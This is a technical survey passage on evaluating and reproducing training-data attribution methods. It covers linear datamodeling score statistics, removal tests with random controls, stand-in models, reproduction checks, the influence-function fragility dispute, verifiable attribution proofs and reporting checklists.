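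Averaging over targets helps less than one might expect, because every target uses the same retrained models. As Heidari and colleagues put it, queries answered by one model share a single retraining run and are not independent replicates. If a subset happens to produce a poor model, the loss may be high on many targets at once. Let c be the average correlation between the chance errors for two targets. The standard error of the mean over Q targets is then

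$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{M-1}\cdot\frac{1+(Q-1)\,c}{Q}}$$

When the scores have no predictive value, the error correlation c for a pair of targets is the rank correlation between their outcomes multiplied by the rank correlation between their predictions. If these are 0.6 and 0.5, c is 0.3. With 100 subsets and 100 targets, the standard error is then 0.056, whereas independent targets would give 0.010. Increasing the number of targets to 1,000 would lower it only to 0.055, but increasing the number of subsets to 400 instead would lower it to 0.028.

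A bootstrap can estimate this uncertainty from the real data. The team draws M subsets with replacement from its list, recalculates the LDS for every target on that draw, averages the scores across targets, and repeats this many times. Hong and colleagues report 95% bootstrap intervals that account for the choice of subsets. Resampling only the targets would leave out the error they share from that choice.

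Error bars in other papers cover different sources of variation. Those in the ASTRA experiments come from ten seeds of the model that produced the scores, so they do not cover the choice of subsets. *dattri* (2024), which describes an open-source attribution library, reports two kinds separately, one from scoring five independently trained models against the same subsets and the other from keeping the training seed fixed and using five new sets of subsets. Both were small except for methods with an LDS near zero. Readers cannot tell which kind is shown if the caption says only "standard error".

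To compare two methods, the team should test both on the same subsets, so that much of the chance variation cancels, and report an interval for the difference. In the limited-access study, TRAK scores from GPT-2 had an LDS of 0.182 before fine-tuning and 0.161 after. With 50 subsets, a gap of 0.021 could easily be due to chance, and separate standard errors for the two LDS values would not be enough to tell.

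The limited-access study took all 50 of its retrained image classifiers from the *dattri* library. Sharing subsets and retrained models this way saves computation and makes results comparable across papers, but two papers that use the same 50 models also share the chance errors in those models. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between papers that use independent sets of models.

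### How many seeds per subset

Training noise lowers the LDS even for a perfect method. Let σ² be the variance of the true average outcome across subsets, and τ² the variance between seeds on one subset. With R seeds per subset, a method that predicts the true averages perfectly has an expected Pearson correlation of about

$$\sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2+\tau^2/R}}$$

If the noise variance is four times the variance between subsets, this ceiling is 0.45 with one seed, 0.85 with ten and 0.98 with 100. An LDS of 0.4 could therefore be close to the best possible result in one experiment and far below it in another.

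A team that can train 1,000 models has to choose between more subsets and more seeds per subset. Suppose a method's true correlation is 0.3 and the noise is as above. With 100 subsets and ten seeds each, the expected result for one target is 0.25, or 2.5 standard errors above zero. With 1,000 subsets and one seed each, the expected result is 0.13, or 4.2 standard errors above zero. The second design is better at detecting that the method works at all, while the first gives a number closer to the true correlation.

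*Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* corrects for this noise. It distinguishes the empirical LDS, computed on the sampled subsets, from the population LDS, computed over all possible subsets of the same size. The correction uses Pearson correlation, where the contribution of training noise is explicit, and then converts the result to a Spearman LDS by assuming that predictions and outcomes are jointly normal. The paper includes code and banks of retraining results. A team that uses such a correction should report both the corrected and uncorrected values, because most published values are uncorrected.

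### What the LDS cannot show

The LDS tests predictions that add up fixed scores. Heidari and colleagues give an example in which no fixed scores can predict the outcome correctly. In it, a model answers a question correctly only if its training data included group 1 or group 2, and also group 3 or group 4.

Suppose a team trains models on every possible half of this dataset. The last column shows the predictions of a method that scores the four groups 4, 1, 2 and 3.

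| Groups in the subset | Correct answer? | Sum of scores |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | No | 5 |
| 1 and 3 | Yes | 6 |
| 1 and 4 | Yes | 7 |
| 2 and 3 | Yes | 3 |
| 2 and 4 | Yes | 4 |
| 3 and 4 | No | 5 |

The two failures are in the middle of the ranking, so the LDS is zero. The failing subsets contain opposite halves of the data, so if one ranks high, the other ranks equally low. Any other scores would therefore also give an LDS of zero, or an undefined LDS if all the sums are equal.

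The result also depends on subset size. If the team trains on three groups at a time, the model always answers correctly, so there is nothing to rank. Leave-one-out retraining also finds no effect for any group, even though removing groups 1 and 2 together makes the model fail. A team that suspects this kind of redundancy should remove whole sets of similar examples and report the result separately.

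How much accuracy is lost by assuming that contributions are additive depends on the task. Heidari and colleagues fitted two kinds of predictor to the results of retraining: additive ones, which sum fixed contributions, and interactive ones, which allow interactions. In a reasoning task with 24 groups, designed to have strong interactions, the additive predictor's normalised squared error was 0.669, against 0.071 for the best interactive one. The gap was smaller when they fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter language model on examples about sport and music, where the additive predictor explained 58% of the variance in held-out results and a single interactive one explained 67%. Because these predictors were fitted directly to retraining results, the figures measure the effect of assuming additivity, not the accuracy of influence functions.

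A high LDS is also weak evidence that a method has scored any one training example correctly. Two random halves of a large dataset differ in thousands of examples, so a method can predict the totals well and still rank the wrong document first. A method can also rank documents well and have a low LDS. Andrew Wang and colleagues note that one badly calibrated, extreme score can ruin the LDS, because it dominates the sum for every subset that contains that example. In a removal test, the same example is only one of the many that the team deletes.

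Publishing the predicted and actual outcomes lets readers check the size of the predictions, which a rank correlation does not measure. According to the limited-access study, an LDS based on models trained with new seeds is poorly suited to methods such as TracIn, which follow a single training run.

### Removing the top-ranked examples

Removal tests evaluate the top of the ranking directly. A team deletes the k highest-ranked examples, retrains the model and measures the change in the target. A variant called the brittleness test measures how many top-ranked examples the team must remove before the model's prediction flips. For a brittleness test, the report should give the numbers of examples the team tried removing, how many seeds had to produce a flip for it to count, and how many predictions never flipped.

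Removing any training examples can change a model, so the test needs a control. In the experiment described earlier, Snel and Schulz removed the top-ranked 10% of training subjects and measured the separation between patients and healthy people (Cohen's d) on the half of those people not used for scoring. As a control, they removed the same number of training subjects at random for each of the ten seeds. Both conditions used the same seed, patients, split into halves and ridge penalty.

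| Disease | d after random removal | d after removing the top-ranked 10% | Average gain over random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type 2 diabetes | 0.603 | 1.439 | 0.84 |
| Chronic kidney disease | 0.358 | 0.919 | 0.56 |
| Multiple sclerosis | 0.665 | 0.871 | 0.21 |
| Cerebrovascular disease | 0.333 | 0.384 | 0.05 |

For type 2 diabetes, d was 0.601 before any removal. Deleting 10% of the training data at random had almost no effect, and deleting half left d at 0.595. The gain over random removal was positive for every disease, seed and removal level. Measuring d on separate people matters because removing whatever weakens the result in the half used for scoring automatically improves the result in that half.

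From this experiment, Snel and Schulz draw three reporting rules:

1. Match every attribution-based removal with a random removal of the same size under the same seeds.
2. Report the difference between the two within each seed, and not only absolute values or ratios of averages.
3. Publish a table of the characteristics of the removed examples alongside the results.

The second rule matters most for small groups. With 84 multiple sclerosis patients for evaluation, d had a standard deviation of 0.15 across seeds, mostly because each seed used a different split of patients. The difference between the two removals had a standard deviation of only 0.03. The paper's abstract does not follow the rule, since it describes the effect for type 2 diabetes as having more than doubled.

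The third rule helps readers judge what the method found. The people it flagged for type 2 diabetes had higher HbA1c, a measure of blood sugar control that the model was not given, which is consistent with some of them having undiagnosed disease. For chronic kidney disease, flagged and unflagged people differed most in ethnicity, which the removal results alone would not have shown. Snel and Schulz say they cannot tell whether this difference reflects a clinical signal or a fairness problem.

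A larger d can come with worse age predictions for some people. After the targeted removal, the model overestimated the ages of diabetes patients by 25.4 years on average, compared with 8.7 years before. Its average error for healthy controls fell by about a year.

All the data come from one British biobank. The cohort has only 168 people with multiple sclerosis, and each of the ten seeds splits the same 168 into halves, so the seeds are not independent samples and the spread between them doesn't show how the result would vary in another population. Ridge regression also has an exact influence formula that neural networks lack. The size of these gains may therefore not carry over to other models, but the reasons for the three rules do not depend on ridge regression.

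Removing random examples controls for the amount of data removed, but not for its type. If the top-ranked examples are mostly cat photographs, removing them also changes the balance of classes. A second control could remove random examples with the same mix of classes or data sources as the top-ranked ones. No source prescribes this control, but it would show whether the ranking adds anything to a simple rule such as "remove cats".

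### When retraining costs too much

Few teams can retrain a large language model once, let alone 100 times, so a common substitute is a smaller stand-in model. The limited-access study tested how well this works for ResNet-9, an image classifier, by calculating TRAK scores on various stand-ins and comparing them with 50 retrained copies of the target model.

| Model that produced the scores | Size relative to the target | LDS |
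|---|---|---|
| ResNet-9 itself | 1 | 0.324 |
| Smaller ResNet-9 | 0.25 | 0.284 |
| TinyResNet | 0.015 | 0.212 |
| Deeper ResNet-9 | 2.28 | 0.277 |
| ResNet-18 | 2.31 | 0.099 |
| Simple fully connected network | 0.041 | 0.052 |

A similar architecture mattered more than a similar size, but it did not guarantee a high LDS. For a transformer that generates music, a nine-layer stand-in reached an LDS of 0.287, compared with 0.458 for the six-layer target and 0.448 for a three-layer stand-in. Training the stand-ins to imitate the target's outputs made little difference.

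This experiment could test the transfer because the target was small enough to retrain. A team that both scores and retrains a small model learns whether the method works at that scale, but has to assume that the result carries over to the large model. The report should therefore name the stand-in and the target, and say which of them the team retrained.

A partial check that takes less compute is to use the scores for a decision and train the large model once. For its language experiments, *Small-to-Large Generalization* trained only three models of each size and used them to score 80 million training examples. It then trained 760-million-parameter models on the selected data and measured their performance on held-out targets. This test can show that the selection is useful, but not that individual scores are accurate. It again needs a control model trained for equally long on a random selection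 of the same size.

Retrieval tests avoid retraining. Li and colleagues built a dataset of 600 images, with 20 for each of 10 subjects, 10 artistic styles and 10 backgrounds. They fine-tuned an image generator on it and prompted it for combinations, such as a certain subject in a certain style. To test attribution for the style of a generated image, they counted the 20 training images in that style as the true contributors and measured the share of the top ten results that were among them. A random ranking would get about 3% right. They call this measure "recall@10", but it is a share of the ten results, not of the 20 contributors, so the formula belongs in the report.

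In a retrieval test, the researchers decide in advance which examples contributed, and they may be wrong. The generator may already have learned a style in its original training, in which case the matching images could have had little effect. A plain search for similar images might also score well, so including one as a baseline shows whether the attribution method does better than similarity alone.

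A team knows more about what caused a behaviour when it plants the training examples itself. It adds data that teaches an unusual behaviour, such as a nonsense reply to a nonsense word, and checks whether the attribution method ranks that data highly. The report should include the planted text, the number of copies, their share of the dataset and the rank of each copy. Training a second model without the planted data is worthwhile because it confirms that the data caused the behaviour. Even then, the test covers only a strong and isolated influence, so a method that passes could still fail on behaviour that depends on thousands of ordinary documents.

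Planted examples most often have wrong labels, which can be too easy to find. In one test, the limited-access study flipped 10% of the labels in a set of 1,000 examples and calculated scores on untrained networks with random parameters. Influence functions, TracIn and TRAK all found the wrong labels more often than chance. A method can therefore pass this test without explaining anything a trained model learned. Running the same test on an untrained copy of the network shows how much of the result doesn't depend on training.

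## Checking a published result

A reader who doubts a published attribution can start with checks that take minutes and move on to ones that require thousands of training runs. No standard prescribes an order, so the one below is inferred from how much time and compute each check takes and how much of the experiment it changes. If little has changed when the first mismatch appears, there are few possible causes to investigate.

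1. Recompute the paper's summary figures from its released scores.
2. Recompute the scores from the released checkpoint, using the original estimator seed.
3. Repeat the scoring with new estimator seeds.
4. Retrain the model.

### From summary figures to scores

A table recomputed from released scores should match the published one to the last printed digit, since the calculation is only arithmetic. Bootstrap intervals may shift slightly if the authors did not publish the resampling seed. If the recomputed LDS has the right size but the wrong sign, the authors probably reversed their removal scores without saying so. If the size is wrong too, they may have pooled the targets instead of averaging over them, used Pearson correlation, or dropped some targets. A reader can try each alternative to see which gives the printed number.

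Before recomputing any scores, it helps to calculate the model's loss on the target samples. If this differs from the published loss, the reader has the wrong weights, tokenizer or prompt template. If it matches, the scores should agree to several digits in 32-bit arithmetic, even on different hardware. They may agree less closely with 16-bit numbers, which carry only two or three digits, or with very weak damping, which magnifies rounding errors. Larger differences often have a pattern, which the reader can find by dividing each recomputed score by the published one. The patterns in the table follow from the formulas in earlier sections.

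| Pattern | Item to look for |
|---|---|
| Every ratio is −1 | Sign convention |
| Every ratio is the same positive number | The factor 1/N, or the solver's step size |
| The ratio is constant for each target but differs between targets | Measurement function, or scaling of the target gradients |
| The ratio is constant for each training example but differs between examples | Sum or mean over tokens, or scaling of the training gradients |
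| Both lists contain the same values in different positions | Numbering of the training examples |
| The ratios vary but the rankings are similar | Damping, solver settings, curvature data or scored layers |
| The rankings are unrelated | Checkpoint or dataset version |

Two omissions at once can blur these patterns, so it helps to correct one and compare again.

A reviewer with little time can recompute the scores for a random sample of targets. If 20 of a paper's 50 targets have faulty scores, checking five at random has a 93% chance of finding at least one of them. If only one target has faulty scores, the chance is 10%.

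### New seeds and new models

A method with no random steps should give the same scores whatever the estimator seed. For other methods, the published spread determines how much agreement to expect. Suppose a paper reports a mean score of 3.0 for one example over five estimator seeds, with a standard deviation of 0.5. If the scores are roughly normally distributed, a sixth run should fall between 1.5 and 4.5 about 95% of the time. A score of 6 would suggest an unreported setting, or so few solver steps or sampled labels that five runs understate the true spread. If the paper reports only one run, a reader who gets 6 needs to run several more seeds to tell a failed reproduction from ordinary noise.

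Retraining with the original training seed tests whether the training setup was recorded completely and accurately. With deterministic settings and the same hardware, the new checkpoint should have the same hash as the old one. If it does not, the likely causes are a missing training setting, a different data order or different library versions. Retraining with new seeds tests whether the result holds for other training runs. Rankings of single examples may barely correlate between seeds, as in several experiments described earlier, but this does not contradict a claim about one model. If the claim was about models in general, the new results should fall within the published spread across training seeds.

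If the original experiment fixed all the randomness, a reader can test its scores more directly. Ilyas and Engstrom define influence as the derivative of the outcome with respect to an example's weight in training. Their method needs training to be smooth, so that doubling a small change in the weight roughly doubles its effect. A reader can check this by training the model with the weight set to 1, 1.01 and 1.02, leaving everything else the same. If the target's loss is 2.000, 2.003 and 2.006, the slope is 0.3, and the published score should be close to that. If the loss is 2.000, 2.003 and 1.990, training is not smooth at this scale, and no single score could predict both changes.

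Many standard training procedures don't meet this requirement. Ilyas and Engstrom found that a simple remedy is to train for a few hundred steps first and treat the result as the starting point. The scores then exclude the effect of data used in those first steps, and a second team needs the saved starting point to repeat the work. Computing MAGIC scores for one target takes three to five times as long as training the model, so a reader who has enough compute to train it can usually check a few targets.

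### A dispute about network size

In *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, Basu, Pope and Feizi (2021) tested whether influence functions predict the results of leave-one-out retraining in neural networks. They began with Iris, a dataset of measurements from 150 flowers of three species, because a network for it is small enough that they could compute the exact Hessian. They trained the network for 60,000 steps and chose the test flower with the highest loss as the target. Then they removed the most influential 16.6% of the training flowers one at a time, and each time continued training from the final parameters for 7,500 steps.

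"Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile" reports that, for a network with one hidden layer of five units, the rank correlation between predicted and actual changes was 0.97 with weight decay (a penalty on large parameters) and 0.51 without it. The correlation fell from 0.82 to 0.56 as the width increased from 8 to 50 units, and it also fell considerably in a network of depth eight. The paper suggests that deeper networks have sharper curvature, which makes a first-order estimate less accurate.

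Each of these correlations is based on at most 25 flowers. If we treat the flowers as independent, the gap between 0.82 and 0.56 is only about 1.7 standard errors, so it could arise by chance in a single run at each width. But Basu and colleagues reported a consistent decline across widths, which is stronger evidence than one pair of values.

In *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions*, Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023) repeated the Iris experiment 50 times for each network. They found no significant effect of depth or width using analysis of variance, which tests whether group averages differ by more than the variation within groups would explain. They attributed the conflict with the earlier study to that study's lack of repetition and statistical tests, and argued that the validation procedure may cause the apparent fragility.

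The two teams' experiments also differed in other ways:

| | Basu and colleagues, Iris | Epifano and colleagues, Iris | Epifano and colleagues, image datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats | None stated | 50 | 10 |
| Target | Highest test loss | Highest test loss | Highest test loss |
| Training points removed | Most influential 16.6% | 40 with the highest training loss | 40 with the largest absolute influence |
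| Inverse Hessian | Exact | Stochastic solver, damping 0.01 | Stochastic solver, damping 0.01 |
| Layers scored | No restriction stated | Last layer | Last layer |

In the Iris replication, the additional training also changed only the last layer. This may explain much of the disagreement, although neither team tested it. Training only the last layer means fitting a linear classifier to fixed features. With cross-entropy loss this is a convex problem, and influence functions work best on convex problems. In the depth experiment, every hidden layer had five units, so the last layer had 18 parameters (15 weights and three biases) at every depth. Adding layers changed the features but not the size of the influence calculation.

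The correlation also depends on which training points are chosen. For a small convolutional network trained on handwritten digits, Basu and colleagues found good correlations among the 100 most influential images and much lower ones among 100 images near the 30th percentile of influence. Choosing points by absolute influence, as Epifano and colleagues did for images, mixes strongly helpful examples with strongly harmful ones. If the 40 points include 20 of each, a method that gets every sign right but orders the points within each group at random will have an average rank correlation of 0.75.

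A single correlation can reveal little about how closely predicted and actual loss changes match. Epifano and colleagues plot both for a small network trained on the Iris dataset and a fully connected network trained on handwritten digits. Each plot has an absolute Spearman correlation of 0.85, but the values match closely apart from their scale in the Iris plot and differ widely in the digit plot. The caption gives only absolute correlations, so readers can't tell from it whether either was negative.

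The replication also found weak estimates on the larger image datasets. The correlation was significant only for the small fully connected network on digits and dropped sharply in larger networks. Epifano and colleagues suspect the retraining step, because the target's loss in the digit experiment jumped during the additional training, as if the model had left its original minimum. The effect they wanted to measure was also tiny, since one image is less than 0.002% of a training set of 60,000.

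Basu and colleagues had a similar problem with ImageNet, which has 1.2 million photographs. Training for two more epochs on the full dataset lowered one test image's loss by 0.68, which could easily hide the effect of removing a single photograph. They still defended continuing training from the final parameters, because in their comparison it gave correlations similar to those from retraining from scratch.

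The replication also has reporting problems. For the effect of size on Iris, it reports p > .05 in a figure caption but p > 0.5 in the text. The first means only that the effect missed the usual threshold for significance, while the second would mean that the data showed hardly any sign of an effect. Even p > 0.5 would not prove that size has no effect. A confidence interval for the change in correlation would show how large an effect the data could have missed. The text also says that the Hessian's largest eigenvalue rose significantly with depth and width, but another caption reports no difference. Epifano and colleagues released their code and raw output, so readers can rerun the tests without training any models.

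The dispute is now mostly of historical interest, because later work changed the test. Bae and colleagues showed in 2022 that influence functions match the proximal Bregman response much better than they match leave-one-out retraining. In the 2024 SOURCE experiments, Bae and colleagues found that correlations dropped sharply for every method when they removed only one training point, while removing larger groups gave clearer results. Hong and colleagues revisited network size in their study of curvature approximations and found that increasing the depth from one layer to four and then eight lowered the LDS for every curvature matrix they tried, including the exact Hessian. Changing the width from 32 to 128 units had a smaller effect.

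Basu and colleagues were therefore probably right about the effect of depth, at least in small networks, but leave-one-out retraining was a poor way to establish it, as Epifano and colleagues argued.

### Rebuilding three methods on GPT-2

When Quirke and colleagues wrote Bergson, they had to implement MAGIC and SOURCE without public code. To check their implementations, they followed Ilyas and Engstrom's experiment with GPT-2 and matched every training setting except two. The batch size was unspecified, so they chose 64. They set the Adam optimizer's root-epsilon setting, which they describe as sensitive, to 10⁻⁶.

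Adam adds root-epsilon to the second moment, v, before taking the square root, so it divides each parameter's update by √(v + ε_root). MAGIC differentiates through this division, and the derivative of 1/√(v + ε_root) with respect to v is

$$-\tfrac12\,(v+\varepsilon_{\rm root})^{-3/2}$$

When v, the optimizer's running average of squared gradients, is close to zero, the derivative of 1/√(v + root-epsilon) with respect to v has a magnitude of about 5 × 10⁸ if root-epsilon is 10⁻⁶, and 5 × 10¹¹ if it is 10⁻⁸. A very small root-epsilon can therefore make the scores numerically unstable. A larger one makes them more stable but also changes training. At 10⁻⁶, for example, it shrinks the updates of parameters whose gradients are typically well below 0.001. A second team that changes root-epsilon is therefore attributing the behaviour of a slightly different model.

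The table compares Quirke and colleagues' results with the original ones. Their 95% intervals come from resampling the 400 retrained models.

| Method | LDS in Bergson | Original result for GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | 0.983 ± 0.005 | Plotted by Ilyas and Engstrom; near 1 when they removed little data |
| SOURCE | 0.387 ± 0.039 | Shown as a bar by Bae and colleagues, for random halves of the data |
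| EK-FAC | 0.257 ± 0.015 | Plotted as a baseline in both papers; below 0.4 in Ilyas and Engstrom's |

Quirke and colleagues call their scores "comparable" to the published ones but don't say how close two scores must be to count as comparable. For MAGIC, the original paper's main text prints scores only for an image classifier (0.96) and for Gemma-2B, a language model larger than GPT-2 (0.97). A reader can therefore compare the new GPT-2 score only with a point on a plot.

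The test conditions may also differ. Ilyas and Engstrom found that MAGIC's LDS falls as the share of data removed rises from 1% to 20%, and the SOURCE paper's GPT-2 result is for removing half. In describing their test, Quirke and colleagues do not say what share they removed or how many checkpoints they used for SOURCE. The configuration files that Bergson saves could supply both. The dataset is also slightly uncertain, because Ilyas and Engstrom call it "Wikitext" but cite a general dataset of English Wikipedia, whereas the SOURCE paper uses WikiText-2.

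The comparison is evidence that the new code works, because MAGIC again scored close to 1 and far above the other methods. The intervals for SOURCE and EK-FAC do not overlap, which supports their ranking in this experiment. But the intervals account only for the choice of retrained models, not for how much the LDS would change with another batch size, root-epsilon or training seed.

A stricter comparison would set a margin in advance for how much comparable scores can differ. Suppose the original paper had printed 0.950 ± 0.010 for MAGIC. The new score would then be higher by 0.033, with an interval of about ±0.011 on the difference, so chance would be unlikely to explain it. With a margin of 0.05, a reader could still call the results comparable, since MAGIC would predict retraining almost perfectly in both.

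### Checking scores without trusting their author

All these checks are harder when the author has a reason to cheat and the reader lacks the resources to repeat the work. *Efficiently Verifiable Proofs of Data Attribution* (Karchmer, Pawelczyk and Neel, 2025) gives the example of a company that pays data contributors according to their scores. The company could halve its payments by halving every score, and the LDS would not reveal this because it compares only rankings. Measuring the prediction errors is not enough either, because a reader does not know how small they could have been.

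Their protocol therefore compares the error of the submitted scores with the lowest error that any set of additive scores could achieve. Let x be a random subset of the training data, with x_i = 1 if example i is included and −1 if it is not, and let f(x) be the outcome of training on it. Take pairs of subsets x and x′ with correlation ρ, and let h(ρ) be the average of f(x)f(x′). Then

$$h(\rho)=B_0+B_1\rho+B_2\rho^2+\cdots$$

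B₀ comes from the average outcome, B₁ from the additive effects of single examples, and the later terms from interactions between examples. Additive scores can't capture interactions, so their lowest possible mean squared error is h(1) − B₀ − B₁. An algorithm from earlier work estimates this error by measuring h at a few correlations and fitting a curve, without finding the best scores.

For example, let f = 3 + 2x₁ + x₁x₂, where each example has a 50% chance of being in the subset. Then h(ρ) = 9 + 4ρ + ρ², and the lowest possible error is 14 − 9 − 4 = 1. The correct score for example 1 is 2. If the company submits 1 instead, the error rises to 2, so a checker can detect the change because the error is 1 above the minimum.

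Estimating the lowest error takes many training runs, so the protocol assigns most of them to the author. For a tolerated gap of ε, it works as follows:

1. The reader draws on the order of 1/ε³ random subsets, in correlated pairs, and sends them to the author with a training seed for each.
2. The reader secretly marks about 1/ε² of them for checking.
3. The author trains a model on each subset with the given seed, and returns all the models together with the attribution scores.
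4. The reader retrains the marked subsets and rejects the scores if any model fails to match.
5. The reader uses the author's models to estimate the lowest possible error, and trains about 1/ε² further models to estimate the error of the submitted scores. If the gap is too large, the reader rejects the scores.

An author who falsifies many models will probably fail the spot checks. Karchmer and colleagues prove that a few false models cannot distort the estimate much. The guarantee holds with high probability, even against an author with unlimited computing power. With ε = 0.1, the formulas give about 1,000 subsets for the author and 100 for each of the reader's two tasks, before constant factors. These numbers do not grow with the dataset, although each training run takes longer on a larger one.

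The paper's outline of the protocol uses the author's models to measure the error of the scores, but the detailed algorithm has the reader train new ones. The detailed algorithm is safer to implement, because the proof relies on those independent training runs.

The spot checks also depend on repeatable training. If training is deterministic, the reader can compare the weights directly. Otherwise, Karchmer and colleagues suggest comparing the models' outputs on held-out data, or their final losses, within a tolerance that they don't specify. One way to set it would be to repeat some honest runs and measure how much they differ. If the tolerance is too tight, honest authors will fail the check, but loosening it makes cheating easier.

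An honest author can also fail because influence functions are approximations, so even correctly calculated scores may be far from the best additive ones. Karchmer and colleagues advise choosing ε with this in mind. The protocol also assumes that the training set is agreed on, so it cannot show that a company used that set to train the model it sells.

This check also gives individual contributors little protection. When each example has a 50% chance of inclusion and the average prediction is correct, the gap equals the sum of the squared differences between the submitted and the best scores. Suppose there are 50,000 examples and every outcome lies between −1 and 1. The squares of the best scores then add up to at most 1, so the root-mean-square of those scores is at most 0.0045. With a tolerance of ε = 0.01, a company could raise one contributor's score by 0.1, more than 20 times that size,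 and still pass. Guaranteeing each score to within 0.0045 would require ε of about 0.00002, and the reader would have to train billions of models.

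## A complete record for one experiment, compared with existing checklists

Anyone checking a published result depends on what the authors wrote down. Most authors already answer reporting questions when they submit a paper, but those questions are better at revealing some omissions than others.

### What existing checklists ask for

NeurIPS, a major machine-learning conference, asks authors whether their paper discloses everything needed to reproduce its main results, as far as this affects the main claims. It also asks about data splits and hyperparameters, error bars, computing resources and access to code. Authors answer yes, no or not applicable, and add a short justification.

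The question about hyperparameters should prompt an author to report the damping, but the residual and the targets are easier to miss. An author who never computed a relative residual can truthfully answer that the paper lists every setting, and one who drew 100 targets from the test set can truthfully answer that the paper names the split. The general question covers both items in principle, but it only helps authors who already know that they affect the result.

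The appendix to the ASTRA paper shows the limits of general checklist questions. In it, Andrew Wang and colleagues cover two NeurIPS checklist topics, statistical significance and software, by explaining their error bars and naming PyTorch 2.5.0 and the Kronfluence library. They don't report residuals, a list of targets or the version of Kronfluence.

The most similar checklist comes from the neighbouring field of feature attribution, which explains a prediction by the parts of the input, such as the words in a sentence, rather than by the training data. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, July 2026) traces many disagreements between feature-attribution methods to five choices that studies often leave unstated: the value function, the reference, the path, the perturbation distribution and the conservation rule. It cites an earlier comparison of six methods on four tasks,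 in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

The value function defines what it means for a feature to be absent. Suppose a model adds two features that are always equal in the data and average 0. For an input where both are 1, removing the second feature gives an output of 1 if we replace it with its average, or 2 if we infer it from the first feature. Training-data attribution has the same problem, because a team can make an example "absent" by retraining from scratch or by continuing training from the final parameters. But the survey excludes explanations based on examples, and none of its five choices concerns a curvature matrix or a solver.

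EvalCards and STREAM are general formats for reporting model evaluations, though STREAM was written for tests of dangerous chemical and biological knowledge. Both cover the test set and the scoring, so they are more relevant to reporting the targets and the aggregation rule than to reporting how influence scores were computed.

| Existing rule | Missing damping | Missing residual | Missing target identifiers | Missing aggregation rule |
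|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS questions | Caught, as a hyperparameter | Not named | Data split only | Not named |
| Five choices in feature attribution | Not named | Not named | Not named | Not named |
| EvalCards and STREAM | Not named | Not named | Partly, through the test set | Partly, through the scoring |

### The fields of a record

The next table combines the evidence from the earlier sections, and no conference or standards body has adopted it. The fields in the first column let a reader understand a ranking, those in the second let another team recompute it, and those in the third let someone compare it with another study. Each field takes a value or a file, because a "yes" is too easy to give.

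| Part of the experiment | Needed to interpret the result | Needed to rerun it | Needed to compare it with other studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score | Formula, sign, scale, measurement function, counterfactual | Code version and full configuration | Whether the loss is a sum or an average |
| Model | Name, size, checkpoint, scored layers | File hashes, tokenizer, training settings, precision | Rule for choosing the checkpoint |
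| Training data | Dataset, definition of one example, candidate pool | Revision, splitting code, identifiers, order | Counts after each filter, duplicates |
| Curvature and solver | Matrix, damping | Fitting data, step size, batch size, iterations, starting point | Relative residual, values tried, selection rule |
| Randomness | Number of runs and their spread | Training and estimator seeds, library versions, hardware | Scores from each run |
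| Targets | Number, selection rule, scored tokens | Exact texts and identifiers | Number considered and dropped |
| Combining scores | Aggregation rule | Order of operations, tie-breaking | Scores before combining |
| Retraining test | Type of test, number of models, control | Subset lists and seeds | Result for each target, source of the error bars |

### The record of ASTRA's GPT-2 experiment

ASTRA's largest experiment fine-tuned GPT-2 on WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles. The table fills in the main fields from the preprint and its appendix. Each field can be stated, recoverable from code or absent. The paper links to Kronfluence but not to code for the experiment itself, so no field here is listed as recoverable from code.

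| Field | Value in the paper | Status |
|---|---|---|
| **To interpret** | | |
| Score | ∇fᵀ(G + λI)⁻¹∇L, defined by removal | Stated |
| Measurement function | Training loss on the target sequence | Stated |
| Sum or mean over tokens | | Absent |
| Model size | | Absent |
| Checkpoint | Final parameters, after 3 epochs | Stated |
| Scored layers | Fully connected (MLP) layers only | Stated |
| Training examples | 4,656 sequences of 512 tokens | Stated |
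| Curvature and damping | Gauss-Newton matrix, λ = 0.011 | Stated |
| Number of targets | 100 sequences | Stated |
| Target selection rule | | Absent |
| Aggregation rule | Mean LDS over targets; mean score over models | Stated |
| **To rerun** | | |
| Training settings | AdamW, constant learning rate 3 × 10⁻⁵, weight decay 0.01, batch size 8 | Stated |
| Solver settings | 300 iterations, step size 0.011, batch size 16, momentum 0.9, λ̃ = 0.011 | Stated |
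| Labels sampled per input for EK-FAC | | Absent |
| Hashes of checkpoint and tokenizer | | Absent |
| Dataset revision and splitting code | | Absent |
| Target texts or identifiers | | Absent |
| Seed values | | Absent |
| PyTorch version | 2.5.0 | Stated |
| Kronfluence version | | Absent |
| Precision and hardware | | Absent |
| **To compare** | | |
| Relative residual | | Absent |
| Rule for choosing the damping | Derived from SOURCE | Stated |
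| Step sizes and iteration counts tried | | Absent |
| Retraining test | 100 random halves, 10 models each | Stated |
| Subset lists | | Absent |
| LDS for each target | | Absent |
| Error bars | One standard error over ten seeds, for single-model scores | Stated |

The paper states 14 of the 28 fields, including eight of the eleven needed to interpret the result. Most of the missing fields concern files that a second team would need to rerun the experiment. Some are easy to overlook because a familiar name seems to fill them. For instance, "GPT-2" refers to a family of four models. Attribution researchers usually mean the smallest, with 124 million parameters, and ASTRA probably used it too, but the paper doesn't give a size.

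The name "WikiText-2" also doesn't fully specify the training data. EleutherAI's *GPT 2 wikitext chunks* describes a model fine-tuned on the same dataset, also cut into sequences of 512 tokens, but with 4,608 training sequences instead of 4,656. With a batch size of 8, three epochs would take 1,728 steps on the smaller version and 1,746 on the larger. A second team that downloaded the wrong version would notice from the count, but not if the two versions had the same number of sequences with different boundaries.

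Two of the stated fields also leave questions open. The first is the damping. Andrew Wang and colleagues averaged SOURCE's values of 1/(ηK) over the segments of training, weighting each segment by its number of steps, K. When the learning rate, η, is constant, the average depends only on the number of segments, 3, and the total number of steps, T = 1,746:

$$\frac{3}{\eta T}=\frac{3}{(3\times10^{-5})\times 1{,}746}\approx 57$$

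The printed value is 0.011, about 5,200 times smaller. AdamW scales each update, which can make the effective learning rate thousands of times higher than the nominal one. This could explain the difference, but the paper gives no conversion. Another team can reuse 0.011 for the same run but couldn't derive the damping for a new one.

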